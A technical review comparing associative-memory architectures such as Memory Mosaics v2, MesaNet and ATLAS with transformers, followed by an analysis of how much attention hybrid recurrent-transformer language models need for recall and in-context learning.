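One associative-memory network, Memory Mosaics v2, beat a transformer of similar size by more than 10 points at learning to classify text from demonstrations. It stores every key-value pair, so it avoids the capacity limit of a fixed-size memory. Other networks that researchers describe as associative memories compress the pairs into a fixed-size state as they process the input. The best of these improve on earlier recurrent models but are still worse than transformers at recall.

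### Memory as regression

Wang, Shi and Fox (2025), in *Test-time regression*, describe both kinds of network in the same terms. A layer memorises its input by fitting a function $m$ that maps each key it has read to the matching value:

$$m_t = \arg\min_m\; \tfrac12 \sum_{i=1}^{t} \gamma_i \,\lVert v_i - m(k_i)\rVert^2 .$$

The layer retrieves by applying $m_t$ to a query. It fits $m_t$ anew for each prompt, while the trained weights stay fixed. The layer's designer chooses how much each pair counts (the weights $\gamma_i$), what kind of function $m$ can be, and how the layer fits it.

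If $m$ has to be linear, it is just a matrix, and its size doesn't depend on the number of pairs. When there are enough pairs, the best such matrix is the least-squares solution

$$M_t = G_t H_t^{-1}, \qquad G_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} v_i k_i^\top, \qquad H_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} k_i k_i^\top .$$

Linear attention uses $G_t$ but not $H_t$, which gives the right answer only if the keys are orthogonal and have length one. Mamba-2 also omits $H_t$ but gives older pairs less weight. DeltaNet takes one gradient descent step for each new pair.

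The three pairs from the first section show what the missing term is worth. Their keys were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and their values 10, 20 and 30, which gives

$$G = (28,\ 44), \qquad H = \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 1.64 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M = G H^{-1} = (12.4,\ 23.2).$$

| Query | Correct value | Linear attention | Delta rule | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 10 | 28 | 14.8 | 12.4 |
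| $k_2$ | 20 | 44 | 26.4 | 23.2 |
| $k_3$ | 30 | 52 | 30 | 26.0 |
| Total squared error | 0 | 1,384 | 64 | 32 |

Least squares halves the delta rule's total error by spreading it over all three pairs. It can't remove the error, because no linear function fits these pairs exactly.

Softmax attention solves a different regression problem. Wang, Shi and Fox show that it is the kernel regression described in the first section if all keys and queries have length one. Kernel regression has no compact summary of past pairs, so the layer has to keep every key-value pair.

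They also tested how much the exact least-squares solution helps with recall. Their models had one layer, 64-dimensional keys and a convolution over two tokens to join each key to its value. Linear attention recalled 64 pairs perfectly at every sequence length but failed with 128. Exact least squares also handled 128. An answer counts as correct if the right token scores highest, so the model could succeed without returning all 128 unrelated values exactly, which 64-dimensional keys don't allow.

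An exact least-squares solution that weights all pairs equally adapts badly when the data change. In another test, the process generating a sequence changed a quarter of the way through. Least squares without decay kept making large errors after the change, while softmax attention adapted quickly because the old keys no longer resembled the new queries.

### MesaNet and ATLAS

Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, built a language model around the exact linear solution. Each layer keeps $G_t$ and $H_t$ as running totals, with decay, and computes

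$$y_t = G_t (H_t + \Lambda)^{-1} q_t ,$$

where $\Lambda$ is a small learned term that keeps the calculation stable. These are essentially the totals that let a fixed-size memory solve linear regression exactly, as an earlier section showed. Instead of inverting the matrix, the layer approaches the answer in repeated steps and can stop once it is accurate enough. With $k$ steps, it needs roughly $k$ times as much computation as linear attention, and storing $H_t$ takes extra memory.

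At sizes up to a billion parameters, MesaNet predicted held-out text better on average than Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet and a transformer with the same overall design. It also beat the other recurrent models on tests of in-context learning and recall, but transformers were still better at recall. Von Oswald and colleagues found that the recurrent models, including MesaNet, predicted well mainly on early tokens, while the transformers were better on later tokens, where there is more context to use.

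*ATLAS* (Behrouz, Li and colleagues, 2025) drops the restriction to linear functions. Its memory is a small two-layer neural network, and the model reads a prompt by training this network on the prompt's key-value pairs. Each update uses a window of recent tokens, whereas DeltaNet uses only the latest one. ATLAS also expands its keys with products of their entries, as Based does, to reduce interference.

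The window seems to be the part of ATLAS that matters most. On common-sense questions, shrinking it to one token lowered the average score from 52.8 to 49.3, while making the memory linear lowered it to 49.7. Replacing the sophisticated optimiser used for updates lowered the average score by only 0.2 points.

| Test | Transformer | Gated DeltaNet | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five artificial tasks, average | 75.5 | 71.0 | 79.5 |
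| Six document-recall tests, average | 53.6 | 40.3 | 43.7 |
| SWDE (facts in web pages) | 84.9 | 63.2 | 66.8 |
| FDA (facts in documents) | 72.5 | 33.4 | 40.7 |

Behrouz and colleagues write in their abstract that ATLAS surpasses transformers on recall-intensive tasks. Their results support this on artificial tasks, but the transformer leads by 10 points on real documents. ATLAS closes about a quarter of the gap between Gated DeltaNet and the transformer. The baseline scores came from earlier papers, so small differences may reflect how each group trained its models, but the 32-point gap on FDA is hard to explain that way.

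A better fitting method thus makes better use of a fixed state, but hasn't made up for discarding the original pairs.

### How a Memory Mosaic completes a pattern

Zhang, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Mosaics*, keep all the pairs and change what goes into them. A transformer computes both the key and the value at a position from the vector at that position. In a Memory Mosaic, the key summarises the recent past and the value includes the near future:

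$$\bar k_T = W_\varphi x_T + \lambda\, \bar k_{T-1}, \qquad \bar v_T = W_\psi x_T + \lambda'\, W_\psi x_{T+1} .$$

The layer then scales both vectors to length one. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the previous token contributes half as much to the key as the current one, and the token before that a quarter as much.

Suppose again that a text contains "Marta Ruiz" and later just "Marta".

1. At the first "Marta", the layer computes a key from that token and, more faintly, the ones before it. It can't compute the value yet because the next token hasn't arrived.
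2. When "Ruiz" arrives, the layer computes the value, which now contains "Ruiz", and stores the pair.
3. At the second "Marta", the layer computes a key in the same way and uses it as the query. The closest match is the stored key from the first "Marta".
4. The layer returns the value stored with that key, which raises the probability of "Ruiz".

The value contains a token that comes after the value's own position, but the layer retrieves the value only once that token has already appeared. The model therefore never sees the token it has to predict.

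A single Memory Mosaics layer does what an ordinary transformer needs two layers to do. Okpekpe and Orvieto found that a short convolution on the keys or values gives one-layer attention the same ability, so it isn't unique to Memory Mosaics.

Memory Mosaics also have no explicit position encoding. The fading average and the one-step look-ahead give the layer enough information about order to recognise a sequence of tokens, but not to pick out a token by its position. The original design replaces a transformer's feed-forward layers with persistent memories, which are lists of key-value pairs that the model learns in training and reuses for every prompt.

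Many separate memories can reduce the number of examples a model needs. Zhang, Nolte and colleagues illustrate this with three moons that orbit a planet at different speeds. If the periods are 4, 5 and 7 days, the full arrangement repeats only after 140 days. An astronomer who looks up the whole arrangement in past records has to wait that long, while one who keeps a separate record for each moon needs only 7 days.

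Zhang, Nolte and colleagues trained two networks with 54 parameters each on sequences with random periods. The network with one memory started predicting well only after a complete cycle of all three moons. The network with three memories did so after one orbit of the slowest moon, because training had assigned one memory to each moon. Making this work reliably took some help, including a cap on the loss while the memories were nearly empty. The researchers suspect that something similar happens in transformers, so the example explains how this kind of network might learn quickly but doesn't show that it learns faster than a transformer.

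### Results at small scale

The first language-model tests compared Memory Mosaics with transformers based on the GPT-2 small design, both trained on about 475 million tokens of simple children's stories. With one layer, the Memory Mosaic predicted new stories slightly better than the transformer. By 18 layers, their performance was indistinguishable.

Zhang, Nolte and colleagues tested the 12-layer models on unfamiliar text, using articles from the Simple English Wikipedia. The transformer stopped improving after 100 to 150 tokens of context, and the Memory Mosaic was clearly better from about the 50th token. This is evidence that the Memory Mosaic adapts faster, which is in-context learning in the loosest sense. But the transformer used a learned vector for each position, which has been a weak choice in several other experiments, and a transformer with rotary encoding might have done better.

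RegBench comes closer to testing whether a model can learn a new task. Memory Mosaics inferred new random automata better than all the architectures that Akyürek and colleagues had tested, across training sets of very different sizes. Memory Mosaics and the transformers had equal parameter counts and the same search over model shapes and training settings.

The advantage is easiest to interpret for the smallest training set, which had 100 automata. The other architectures had mostly learned those 100 languages (the transformer's accuracy on them was 85.6%), but they scored only about 45% on new languages. They had apparently learned the languages without learning how to infer a language from a prompt.

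Accuracy also overstates how well the Memory Mosaic did on the 100 familiar languages. It chose an allowed symbol 95.9% of the time, but its predicted probabilities were further from the true ones than the transformer's, with a total variation distance of 0.42 against 0.31. On new languages, it did better than the transformer on both measures.

A plain transformer is not the strongest possible rival on RegBench, however, since the hybrid MambaFormer outperformed it there with much less training.

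### What version 2 changes

Zhang and Bottou made three changes before scaling the design up. The first adjusts how selective retrieval is. The parameter $\beta$ sets how sharply the memory favours the closest keys, and in version 2 it grows with the number of stored pairs $n$:

$$\beta = \beta_1 n^{\alpha} + \beta_0 .$$

A memory with few pairs has to average over fairly distant ones to get a stable estimate, while a memory with many can rely on just the closest. Before training, $\beta$ is about 25 for 100 pairs and 101 for 10,000. If one stored key matches the query exactly and another has a dot product of 0.9 with it, the second pair gets 8% as much weight as the first in a memory of 100 pairs, but only 0.004% as much in a memory of 10,000. Training can then adjust all three parameters.

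The second change makes the keys depend on content:

$$\bar k_T = g_T\, W_\varphi x_T + \lambda_T\, \bar k_{T-1} .$$

Both $g_T$ and $\lambda_T$ now depend on the current token, much as the gates in Mamba do. In the original design, extra dashes in "tom - - - and - - - jerry" would push "tom" further into the past and change the key. Version 2 can learn to keep the dashes from changing the key much. The recurrence only builds the keys, and the layer still stores every pair.

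Third, each layer has separate short-term and long-term memories with different weights. The short-term memory covers the latest 256 tokens. The long-term memory leaves out the latest 64 tokens in use, and a random number of them, from 64 to 256, during training, so the two memories overlap. Zhang and Bottou split the memory because the original model's attention depended strongly on position for nearby tokens but hardly at all for distant ones. They also replaced the persistent memories with ordinary feed-forward layers, which need less computation.

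### The large experiment

Zhang and Bottou trained a large version 2 model and a Llama-style transformer on a trillion tokens each. Both models had 32 layers and a width of 4,096. Training used texts of 4,096 tokens, and fine-tuning then used texts of 32,768. The researchers also trained a smaller pair, about the size of a 1.5-billion-parameter Llama, on 200 billion tokens.

| Large models | Transformer | Memory Mosaics v2 |
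|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8.8 billion | 9.9 billion |
| Operations per token, with 256 tokens of context | 16.7 billion | 18.9 billion |
| Average on 19 standard benchmarks | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| Average on the 13 that barely use long-term memory | 57.1 | 56.8 |

The models had evidently learned about the same amount in pretraining, but their scores differed when the answer had to come from a long prompt. In two tests from RULER, a collection of long-context tasks, the prompt contains many unrelated articles followed by a question about one of them.

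| Model | Training tokens | 4k prompt | 8k | 16k | 32k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1 trillion | 51.2 | 48.8 | 44.7 | 41.1 |
| Transformer, modified | 8 trillion | 59.2 | 54.5 | 50.9 | 46.9 |
| Memory Mosaics v2 | 1 trillion | 58.9 | 55.5 | 54.9 | 53.4 |
| The same without long-term memory | 1 trillion | 38.5 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 20.2 |

The transformer with eight times as much training data matched version 2 on the shortest prompts but scored 6.5 points lower on the longest. A simple needle test would not have shown this difference, since both large models trained on a trillion tokens scored at least 99.6% on it at every length.

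Zhang and Bottou tested learning from demonstrations on Banking77, TacRED and GoEmotions, with one example per class in each shot. When the labels were meaningful words, version 2 improved with more shots, while the transformer got worse. Version 2 led by more than 10 points, and by even more between the small models. It also led on all three datasets with anonymous labels such as "class_00".

The transformer trained on 8 trillion tokens roughly matched version 2 on meaningful labels such as "card arrival". It stayed far behind on anonymous labels such as "class_00", where it also did worse than transformers with less training. Zhang and Bottou conclude that more data can't easily replace the change of architecture. The results fit this conclusion, because extra pretraining should help a model understand meaningful labels but not anonymous ones.

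Because Zhang and Bottou left fixed-state models out, the experiment says nothing new about how such models compare with transformers or with version 2.

### How much of the lead comes from the architecture?

Several choices favoured the transformer or were neutral. Zhang and Bottou searched for pretraining settings for the transformer, then reused them for version 2. Version 2 had 12.5% more parameters, but they report that it keeps a lead of more than 10 points on both the document questions and TacRED when parameters or computation are equal. The transformer baseline doesn't look badly trained either. It scored 41.1 on the 32k document questions, compared with 44.7 for Mistral 7B and 41.3 for the larger Mixtral, both public transformers.

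Picking the best of four prompt formats (see the previous section) is unlikely to explain a 10-point lead. It would account for the whole lead only if the standard deviation of version 2's scores across formats were about 10 points larger than the transformer's. Transformers are known to be sensitive to prompt format, so the selection could just as well have helped the transformer.

The fine-tuning on long texts is a more serious problem. Before it, the large models scored similarly on 4k document questions, with 57.7 for the transformer and 59.3 for version 2. Afterwards, version 2 scored 58.9 but the transformer only 51.2, so the gap grew from 1.6 to 7.7 points on prompts that both could already handle.

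The method used to extend the context therefore seems to have damaged the transformer. If the transformer lost as much at 32k, this would account for about half of the 12.3-point gap there. The many-shot results may have the same problem, since testing with many demonstrations requires an extended context. Zhang and Bottou don't describe searching for the best way to extend the transformer's context. They found that it was still behind after 800 fine-tuning steps, while version 2 reached its best score after only two steps. Version 2 is therefore much easier to extend, but this doesn't show how well a carefully extended transformer would learn from demonstrations.

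The transformer used rotary position encoding, which works poorly beyond the training length, while version 2 had no explicit position encoding. The large version 2 scored 46.4 on 16k-token prompts, four times its training length, and 26.5 on 32k-token prompts, without any fine-tuning on long text.

Part of this ability comes from the training procedure. When Zhang and Bottou trained the small version 2 without randomly varying the long-term memory, it scored 15.9 on 32k prompts, compared with 31.7 with the variation. The transformer had no comparable preparation for longer prompts. A baseline with less positional encoding, or with randomly varied positions in training, would help separate these effects.

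Version 2 mixes neighbouring tokens, building each key from several and each value from two. The transformer had no such mechanism, although Allen-Zhu found that adding one, in the form of short convolutions, can improve a transformer.

Zhang and Bottou gave a transformer only one part of their design, the split into short-term and long-term attention, and it didn't help the transformer learn from demonstrations. A transformer can also use the same vector as key and query, scale its attention scores with the length of the prompt, and build its keys from several tokens, but Zhang and Bottou describe the first two (symmetric keys and queries, and adaptive bandwidth) as not applicable to transformers. The missing experiment would test a transformer with all three parts and version 2 without them.

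The 8-trillion-token baseline is also an imperfect comparison. It shares keys and values between attention heads to save memory, which leaves it less room to store distinctions between examples and might explain why it did worse on anonymous labels. It also trained on texts of 8,000 tokens instead of 4,000, which should have helped it on long prompts. Zhang and Bottou don't say whether its training text came from the same mixture. The comparison shows that this transformer would need more than eight times the data to catch up on anonymous labels, if it could catch up at all, but it doesn't show that extra data alone made no difference.

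Zhang and Bottou trained one model of each design at each size, so the variation between training runs is unknown. The lead is unlikely to be due to a lucky run, because it appears on three datasets, with two kinds of labels and at two sizes. But all of these results come from the architecture's developers, and nobody outside the group seems to have published a replication of the large experiment so far. Zhang and Bottou presented the work at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in December 2025 and have published their code.

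### Is it still attention?

The link between associative memory and softmax attention is older than Memory Mosaics. *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval* (2026) builds on earlier work that derived softmax attention from modern Hopfield networks, a class of associative memories. It also applies the theory to an ordinary Llama model with 8 billion parameters, where the context seems to narrow down the relevant memories before the query selects among them. On this view, every transformer is already an associative-memory network, and Memory Mosaics are transformers with shared keys and queries, a different way of building the stored pairs, and no position encoding. Zhang, Nolte and colleagues called their design "an architecture that remains very close to standard transformers".

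Zhang and Bottou later argued that version 2 is a different architecture, not just a transformer variant, because splitting attention into long-term and short-term parts didn't help a transformer. This one result is weak support, since the split may only help when combined with the new keys. A better argument is that the retrieval formula doesn't determine what a model can do in one layer. A single Memory Mosaic layer can complete "Marta Ruiz" and a single standard attention layer can't, even though both compute the same kind of weighted average.

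Whether Memory Mosaics count as an alternative to attention depends on what the alternative is supposed to achieve. They don't qualify if the aim is to learn from demonstrations without comparing the query with every stored key, because they rely on that comparison. They are a real alternative to the standard transformer layer for anyone who wants better learning from the same stored prompt and can accept similar computing requirements, since the long-term memory and the work of searching it both grow with the prompt. Zhang and Bottou say that efficiency was not their goal, and they suggest approximate search and a hierarchy of memories to reduce the computation for very long prompts.

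## How much attention does a hybrid model need?

A hybrid model can match a transformer on many retrieval tests with full attention in a quarter of its layers, and sometimes in far fewer. The number of attention layers matters because they use nearly all the memory. In a 7-billion-parameter design from *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026), a full-attention layer stores 537 megabytes after 32,000 tokens, while a Gated DeltaNet layer stores 1.1 megabytes.

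### One attention layer in eight

MambaFormer had shown on small artificial tasks that a mixture can combine the strengths of both architectures. *Jamba* (2024) reports a similar result for language models. Its developers trained a transformer, a pure Mamba and a hybrid, each with 1.3 billion parameters, on 250 billion tokens. The pure Mamba did about as well as the transformer on most benchmarks and at predicting text, but much worse on three tasks:

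| Model | IMDB (film reviews) | QuAC (questions in a dialogue) | NarrativeQA (questions about stories) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 84.1 | 27.9 | 45.8 |
| Mamba | 48.8 | 20.2 | 27.7 |
| Hybrid | 90.9 | 26.6 | 43.7 |

On IMDB, Mamba often answered "Very Good", "Funny" or "3/10" instead of "Positive" or "Negative", so it may have classified many reviews correctly even though its score looks like guessing between two labels. It had failed to learn from the demonstrations which words count as answers. Comparing the probabilities of the two permitted labels would have shown whether it could still tell positive reviews from negative ones.

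The hybrid followed the format even though only one in every eight layers used attention. The developers found 12 heads in its three attention layers that looked like induction heads. In an example they call anecdotal, one of these heads, at the colon before the missing label, attended to the labels that followed earlier colons. This could explain why the hybrid used a permitted label, but not how it chose the right one, because both labels follow colons.

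"Jamba: A Hybrid Transformer-Mamba Language Model" also tests the full-size Jamba, which has 12 billion active parameters, on four classification datasets with 50 to 150 labels each. The prompts contain up to 128,000 tokens of demonstrations. Jamba beat the transformer Mixtral on two of the datasets, especially with many examples, and tied on the other two. This shows that a model with only a few attention layers can use very long lists of demonstrations, but it doesn't isolate the effect of architecture because the two models were trained differently.

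### How a few heads restore retrieval

*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025) finds that retrieval depends on a few heads that work in two stages.

1. A gather head condenses each option into the vector at a single token.
2. In a later layer, an aggregate head uses these summaries to retrieve the option that the question calls for.

State-space models also learn this procedure, but their heads select less sharply. In hybrids, the attention layers perform the second stage. This fits the early MMLU results from Waleffe and colleagues, whose recurrent models contained the knowledge but did poorly when the prompt listed the options.

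If only a few heads do this work, a hybrid should need only those heads. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) tests this by converting transformers into hybrids that keep just their gather-and-aggregate heads. These hybrids were about as accurate as earlier converted models that kept far more attention, and their recurrent states could be smaller too. But a few state-space heads still affected retrieval.

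One thing recurrent layers can contribute is the query. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, studied two families of released hybrids, Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0. Each prompt contained eight pairs such as "mango=wood" and a question about one of them. In the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, they identified the attention layer where the answer first became available and tested the three recurrent layers just before it:

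1. They ran a prompt that asked about "banana" and saved the output of the three layers at the last token.
2. They ran a second prompt with the same pairs that asked about "ginger", but inserted the saved output.
3. They checked which value the model gave.

The model gave the value for "banana" 99% of the time. Output from the other groups of recurrent layers never had this effect. Further tests showed that the three layers mainly determine the attention layer's query, not the keys it searches.

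The model can still answer correctly without them, though. When Zeng and colleagues removed the three layers' recurrent computation, the attention layer's weight on the right pair fell from 83% to 6%, but accuracy stayed at 100% because later attention layers found the answer. In the smallest Qwen3.5, which had less redundancy, accuracy fell to 13%.

The computation transfers between architectures. When Zeng and colleagues removed the corresponding layers from a 7-billion-parameter Granite model, which uses Mamba-2, its accuracy fell to zero. Inserting the Gated DeltaNet layers from Qwen3.5 restored accuracy to 94%, with only a linear conversion between the two models' internal vectors.

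The recurrent layers in this experiment only had to carry one word across a few tokens, because the prompt repeated the key just before the answer ("The value of mango is"). Attention searched the rest of the prompt. This division fits Allen-Zhu's view that recurrent layers are good at stored knowledge and very short contexts, but that attention is necessary for recalling anything more than a few hundred tokens back.

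In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1 models read a context, then deleted one of their two memories, the key-value cache or the recurrent state, before asking a question. The models kept 64% to 98% of their normal accuracy at looking up items when they had only the cache, but found none when they had only the recurrent state.

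The result reversed when the context told the models which language to answer in. They kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy with only the recurrent state. With only the cache, they followed the instruction about 1% of the time, although they could still name the language when asked.

Deleting one memory puts a model in a condition that didn't occur in training, and this alone could cause failures. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also combined the cache from one context with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the answer contained the value from the cache's context in the language requested in the recurrent state's context.

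Learning from demonstrations may use both memories, one for how to answer in general and the other for particular examples, but nobody has tested that with this method. In Jamba's IMDB result, the pure Mamba failed to adopt the permitted labels, which suggests that models handle a set of labels more like a list of items than like a choice of language.

### Faster learning on one retrieval task, slower on another

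In *Retrievit*, Pantazopoulos and colleagues trained transformers, state-space models and hybrids with 151 to 167 million parameters and roughly equal computation. Some hybrids had one to four Mamba blocks before each transformer block, while others ran the two kinds of block side by side. The table shows how much training each kind of model needed to reach 95% accuracy.

| Model | N-gram retrieval, up to 100 tokens | Position retrieval, 200 tokens |
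|---|---|---|
| Hybrids | Fastest, with about a tenth of the data that state-space models needed | About 12 million examples |
| Transformer with rotary encoding | Slower than most hybrids | About 7 million |
| Transformer without position encoding | As slow as the state-space models | About 12 million |
| Mamba and Mamba-2 | Slowest | Not reached after 20 million |

On n-gram retrieval, hybrids with one transformer block after every four Mamba blocks did far better than models with none. With a transformer block after every three or fewer Mamba blocks, the hybrids learned faster than the pure transformer. These hybrids had the smallest recurrent states in the study, so a larger state can't explain their lead.

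The ranking was different for position retrieval, in which the model names a token's position: hybrids with more transformer blocks came closer to the transformer but did not beat it. Pantazopoulos and colleagues found that models with Mamba blocks represent neighbouring positions with similar vectors, which they suspect makes exact positions harder to learn. They did not test this by changing the vectors.

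This ranking depends on the amount of training. If training had stopped at 5 million examples, the transformer would have ranked last. Its predictions were no better than guessing for about the first 7 million examples, then became accurate almost at once. The models with Mamba blocks began to improve after about 2 million, first on tokens near the start and end of the sequence.

The pure state-space models' failure is weaker evidence because the study tried only three learning rates, none above 0.0001. In Boesch and Wee's recall experiments, a recurrent model succeeded at a learning rate of 0.003.

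Hybrids also handled longer inputs best. After training on n-gram retrieval with at most 100 tokens, their accuracy stayed nearly perfect until the test sequences approached 1,000 tokens. The transformer with rotary encoding did poorly beyond its training length, and removing the encoding brought it to about the level of Mamba-2. The hybrid ratio that was best for fast learning was not the best for long inputs. Hybrids with fewer transformer blocks did better on those, probably because every transformer block used rotary encoding.

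Another test repeated the query up to ten times in the sequence, each time with a different continuation. When the query came first, Mamba-2 output the continuation from the last part of the sequence more than 80% of the time. The transformer and the alternating hybrids output continuations evenly from all parts. A model with a similar preference in few-shot learning would mostly ignore the earlier demonstrations.

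### Recall depends on the ratio more than text prediction does

Several developers chose how much attention to use by comparing prediction loss, which hardly changes with the amount of attention. Waleffe and colleagues compared the loss of 130-million-parameter models with different shares of attention, then used about 8% in larger models. Jamba's developers found no real difference between three and seven Mamba layers per attention layer, but they reported this comparison only for standard benchmarks and text prediction.

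*A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* also measured recall. The study covers 72 models with six kinds of recurrent layer. For the four kinds with usable recall, this table gives the average over six zero-shot benchmarks and the average on RULER, the collection of long-context tests. A transformer scored 42.3 on recall, and the last column shows how much of the gap to that score each ratio closed.

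| Recurrent layers per attention layer | Benchmarks | Recall | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attention | 47.2 | 25.6 | 0% |
| 24 | 47.6 | 33.8 | 49% |
| 12 | 47.8 | 34.0 | 50% |
| 6 | 48.0 | 39.0 | 80% |
| 3 | 47.9 | 39.7 | 84% |

A very small amount of attention thus closed about half the gap. The paper says going from 24:1 to 3:1 nearly doubles recall, but these averages rise by only 17%. It also says recall levels off around 3:1, but the experiment can't establish this because no hybrid had more attention than that. Individual results are also noisy. DeltaNet hybrids scored 41.7 at 24:1 but only 35.2 at 12:1, despite having more attention at 12:1.

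The best recurrent layer for a pure model may not be the best for a hybrid. Without attention, Gated DeltaNet scored 35.6 on recall and HGRN-2, another gated design, scored 20.3. With one attention layer for every six recurrent layers, HGRN-2 scored slightly higher, at 43.4 to Gated DeltaNet's 42.5.

A hybrid's average score can also hide tasks on which it still trails a transformer. The best Gated DeltaNet hybrid averaged 44.0 against the transformer's 42.3 and found single planted facts much more often (87.5% against 55.9%), but it scored 30.0 on questions about a passage, where the transformer scored 41.2.

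*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a similar sweep by the developers of Kimi Linear, a hybrid from the Chinese lab Moonshot. Validation perplexity was 5.65 at 3:1, 5.66 at 1:1, 5.70 at 7:1 and 5.77 for full attention alone. The review argues that 3:1 is an empirical sweet spot because the teams behind Kimi, Qwen and Olmo Hybrid reached it independently. Olmo Hybrid is weak evidence, because its developers knew of the other two models and reused a 3:1 pattern already in their transformer.

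### Where the attention layers go

Cooper and colleagues prove that no order of layers is best for every task. For any order, they construct a task that this order can solve with less memory than any other order of the same depth. In their setting, attention layers can access only a window of recent tokens.

Suppose a prompt contains a list of 1,000 items, a question about one of them, and then a long stretch of filler before the answer. If the attention layer comes first, it can find the item while the list is still within its window. The recurrent layer then carries only that item to the end, which takes about 10 bits if there are 1,000 possible items. If the recurrent layer comes first, it has to store the whole list, about 10,000 bits, until the question arrives, because the attention layer's window doesn't reach back to the list from the end of the prompt.

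Experiments under a fixed memory budget matched this prediction. Cooper and colleagues tested all 16 ways to arrange four attention or Mamba layers on a task that required finding tokens and carrying them forward. The eleven arrangements with an attention layer somewhere before a Mamba layer each scored 100% in all three runs. The other five scored below 100% even in their best runs, with scores from 87.1% for four attention layers down to 12.5% for four Mamba layers.

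In eight-layer models tested on associative recall, two attention layers followed by Mamba layers worked best. This result may not carry over to hybrids with full attention, whose last layer can still attend to the beginning of the prompt. The opposite order is also useful, since recurrent layers in Qwen3.5 prepare the query for the attention layer that follows. A repeating pattern contains both orders, so it is a sensible default.

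Attention layers in the right places don't necessarily learn to retrieve. *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained small hybrids with two attention layers and two recurrent layers to copy five digits across a gap of 64 or 8,192 tokens. The recurrent layers learned the task first, and the attention layers then contributed little. When the researchers froze the recurrent layers' weights partway through training, the attention layers began to learn retrieval almost immediately. Once some layers solve a task, the small remaining error gives the others little to learn from.

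Shen and colleagues then trained language models with up to a billion parameters, freezing the recurrent layers early in training. They report better retrieval and lower loss than with ordinary training. Their claim that attention usually fails to learn retrieval in hybrids conflicts with the tests of Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1, where attention did nearly all the retrieval. Still, the amount of attention a hybrid needs evidently depends on how developers train it.

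### Olmo Hybrid against Olmo 3

The largest of these comparisons is between Olmo 3, a transformer with 6.8 billion parameters, and Olmo Hybrid, which has 7.0 billion. Merrill and colleagues trained Olmo Hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens, using the same tokenizer, training data and most of the same settings as Olmo 3. In Olmo 3, three of every four layers use windowed attention over the latest 4,096 tokens, and the fourth uses full attention. Olmo Hybrid replaces the windowed layers with Gated DeltaNet and keeps the full-attention layers.

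The experiment therefore compares two ways to fill the other three quarters of a model, and doesn't test whether recurrence can replace full attention. It is consistent with Allen-Zhu's prediction that recurrent layers could at most replace windowed attention over a few thousand tokens.

Olmo Hybrid reached Olmo 3's final MMLU accuracy with 49% fewer tokens and matched its loss on web text with 35% fewer. After the main training stage, it was ahead on mathematics and multiple-choice questions but behind on code and general question answering. After a second stage, it led in all five areas, but the settings were less closely matched in that stage. Olmo Hybrid used batches twice as large and a lightly filtered version of Olmo 3's data mixture.

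On long prompts, part of its lead comes from a different method for extending the context. YaRN, the method used for Olmo 3, rescales the rotary encoding, while DroPE removes it. These are the RULER scores:

| Model | Method | 4k | 8k | 16k | 32k | 64k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | YaRN | 95.8 | 89.3 | 83.2 | 78.9 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid | YaRN | 92.8 | 91.3 | 90.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid | DroPE | 92.2 | 89.8 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 85.0 |

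Merrill and colleagues emphasise a gain of 14.1 points at 64,000 tokens, but the gain is 6.0 points when both models use the same method. At 4,000 tokens, Olmo 3 is 3 points ahead.

They also give a theoretical reason to combine the two kinds of layer. Suppose a program stores the list 0, 1, 0, 0, sets *a* to 3 and *c* to 2, swaps their values, and then reads the list entry at position *a*, counting from zero. Recurrence can track that *a* is now 2, and attention can look up the entry, which is 0. Under standard assumptions, neither a transformer nor a pure Gated DeltaNet can solve the general version of this problem, but a hybrid can.

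### Which tokens each model predicts better

Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, gave both Olmo models the same texts and compared their losses on every token:

$$\Delta_i = \log p_{\text{hybrid}}(x_i \mid x_{<i}) - \log p_{\text{transformer}}(x_i \mid x_{<i}) .$$

The average difference was 0.0384 for content words such as nouns and verbs, so the hybrid typically gave the correct word a 3.9% higher probability. The advantage was 2.4% for function words such as "of" and "the", and it almost disappeared when a token completed a long sequence that had already occurred in the text.

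Artificial tests showed a similar split. The hybrid was better at remembering which person had which role or attribute, while the transformer was better at closing brackets at every distance from 32 to 1,024 tokens. All these tests required information from earlier in the text, so distance alone doesn't determine which model does better.

Induction heads complete repeated sequences, so the hybrid's lower loss doesn't come from copying the prompt more accurately. Li and Merrill suggest that it may come from keeping better track of people, objects and topics as a text develops. Better tracking could help with some uses of a prompt, but these measurements don't show how much either model gains from demonstrations.

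Li and Merrill also compared three smaller models, with a billion parameters each: a transformer, a pure Gated DeltaNet, which has no attention, and a 3:1 hybrid. Overall, the pure Gated DeltaNet predicted text about as well as the transformer. On content words that didn't complete a repeated sequence, it did better than the transformer, and the hybrid did better still. On tokens that completed a repeated five-token sequence, its loss was 0.10 to 0.20 higher than the other two models' losses, so it gave the correct token a 10% to 18% lower probability. The hybrid's lead on content words is unsurprising, because Li and Merrill chose those categories after finding that they favoured the larger hybrid. The pure recurrent model's weakness at copying is more informative, because it wasn't visible in the model's overall loss.

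### What the adoption of hybrids shows

Hybrids are now common among open-weight models:

| Family | Recurrent part | Recurrent layers per attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| Jamba | Mamba | 7 |
| Granite 4.0 (models tested by Zeng and colleagues) | Mamba-2 | 9 |
| Qwen3.5 | Gated DeltaNet | 3 |
| Kimi Linear | Kimi Delta Attention | 3 |
| Olmo Hybrid | Gated DeltaNet | 3 |
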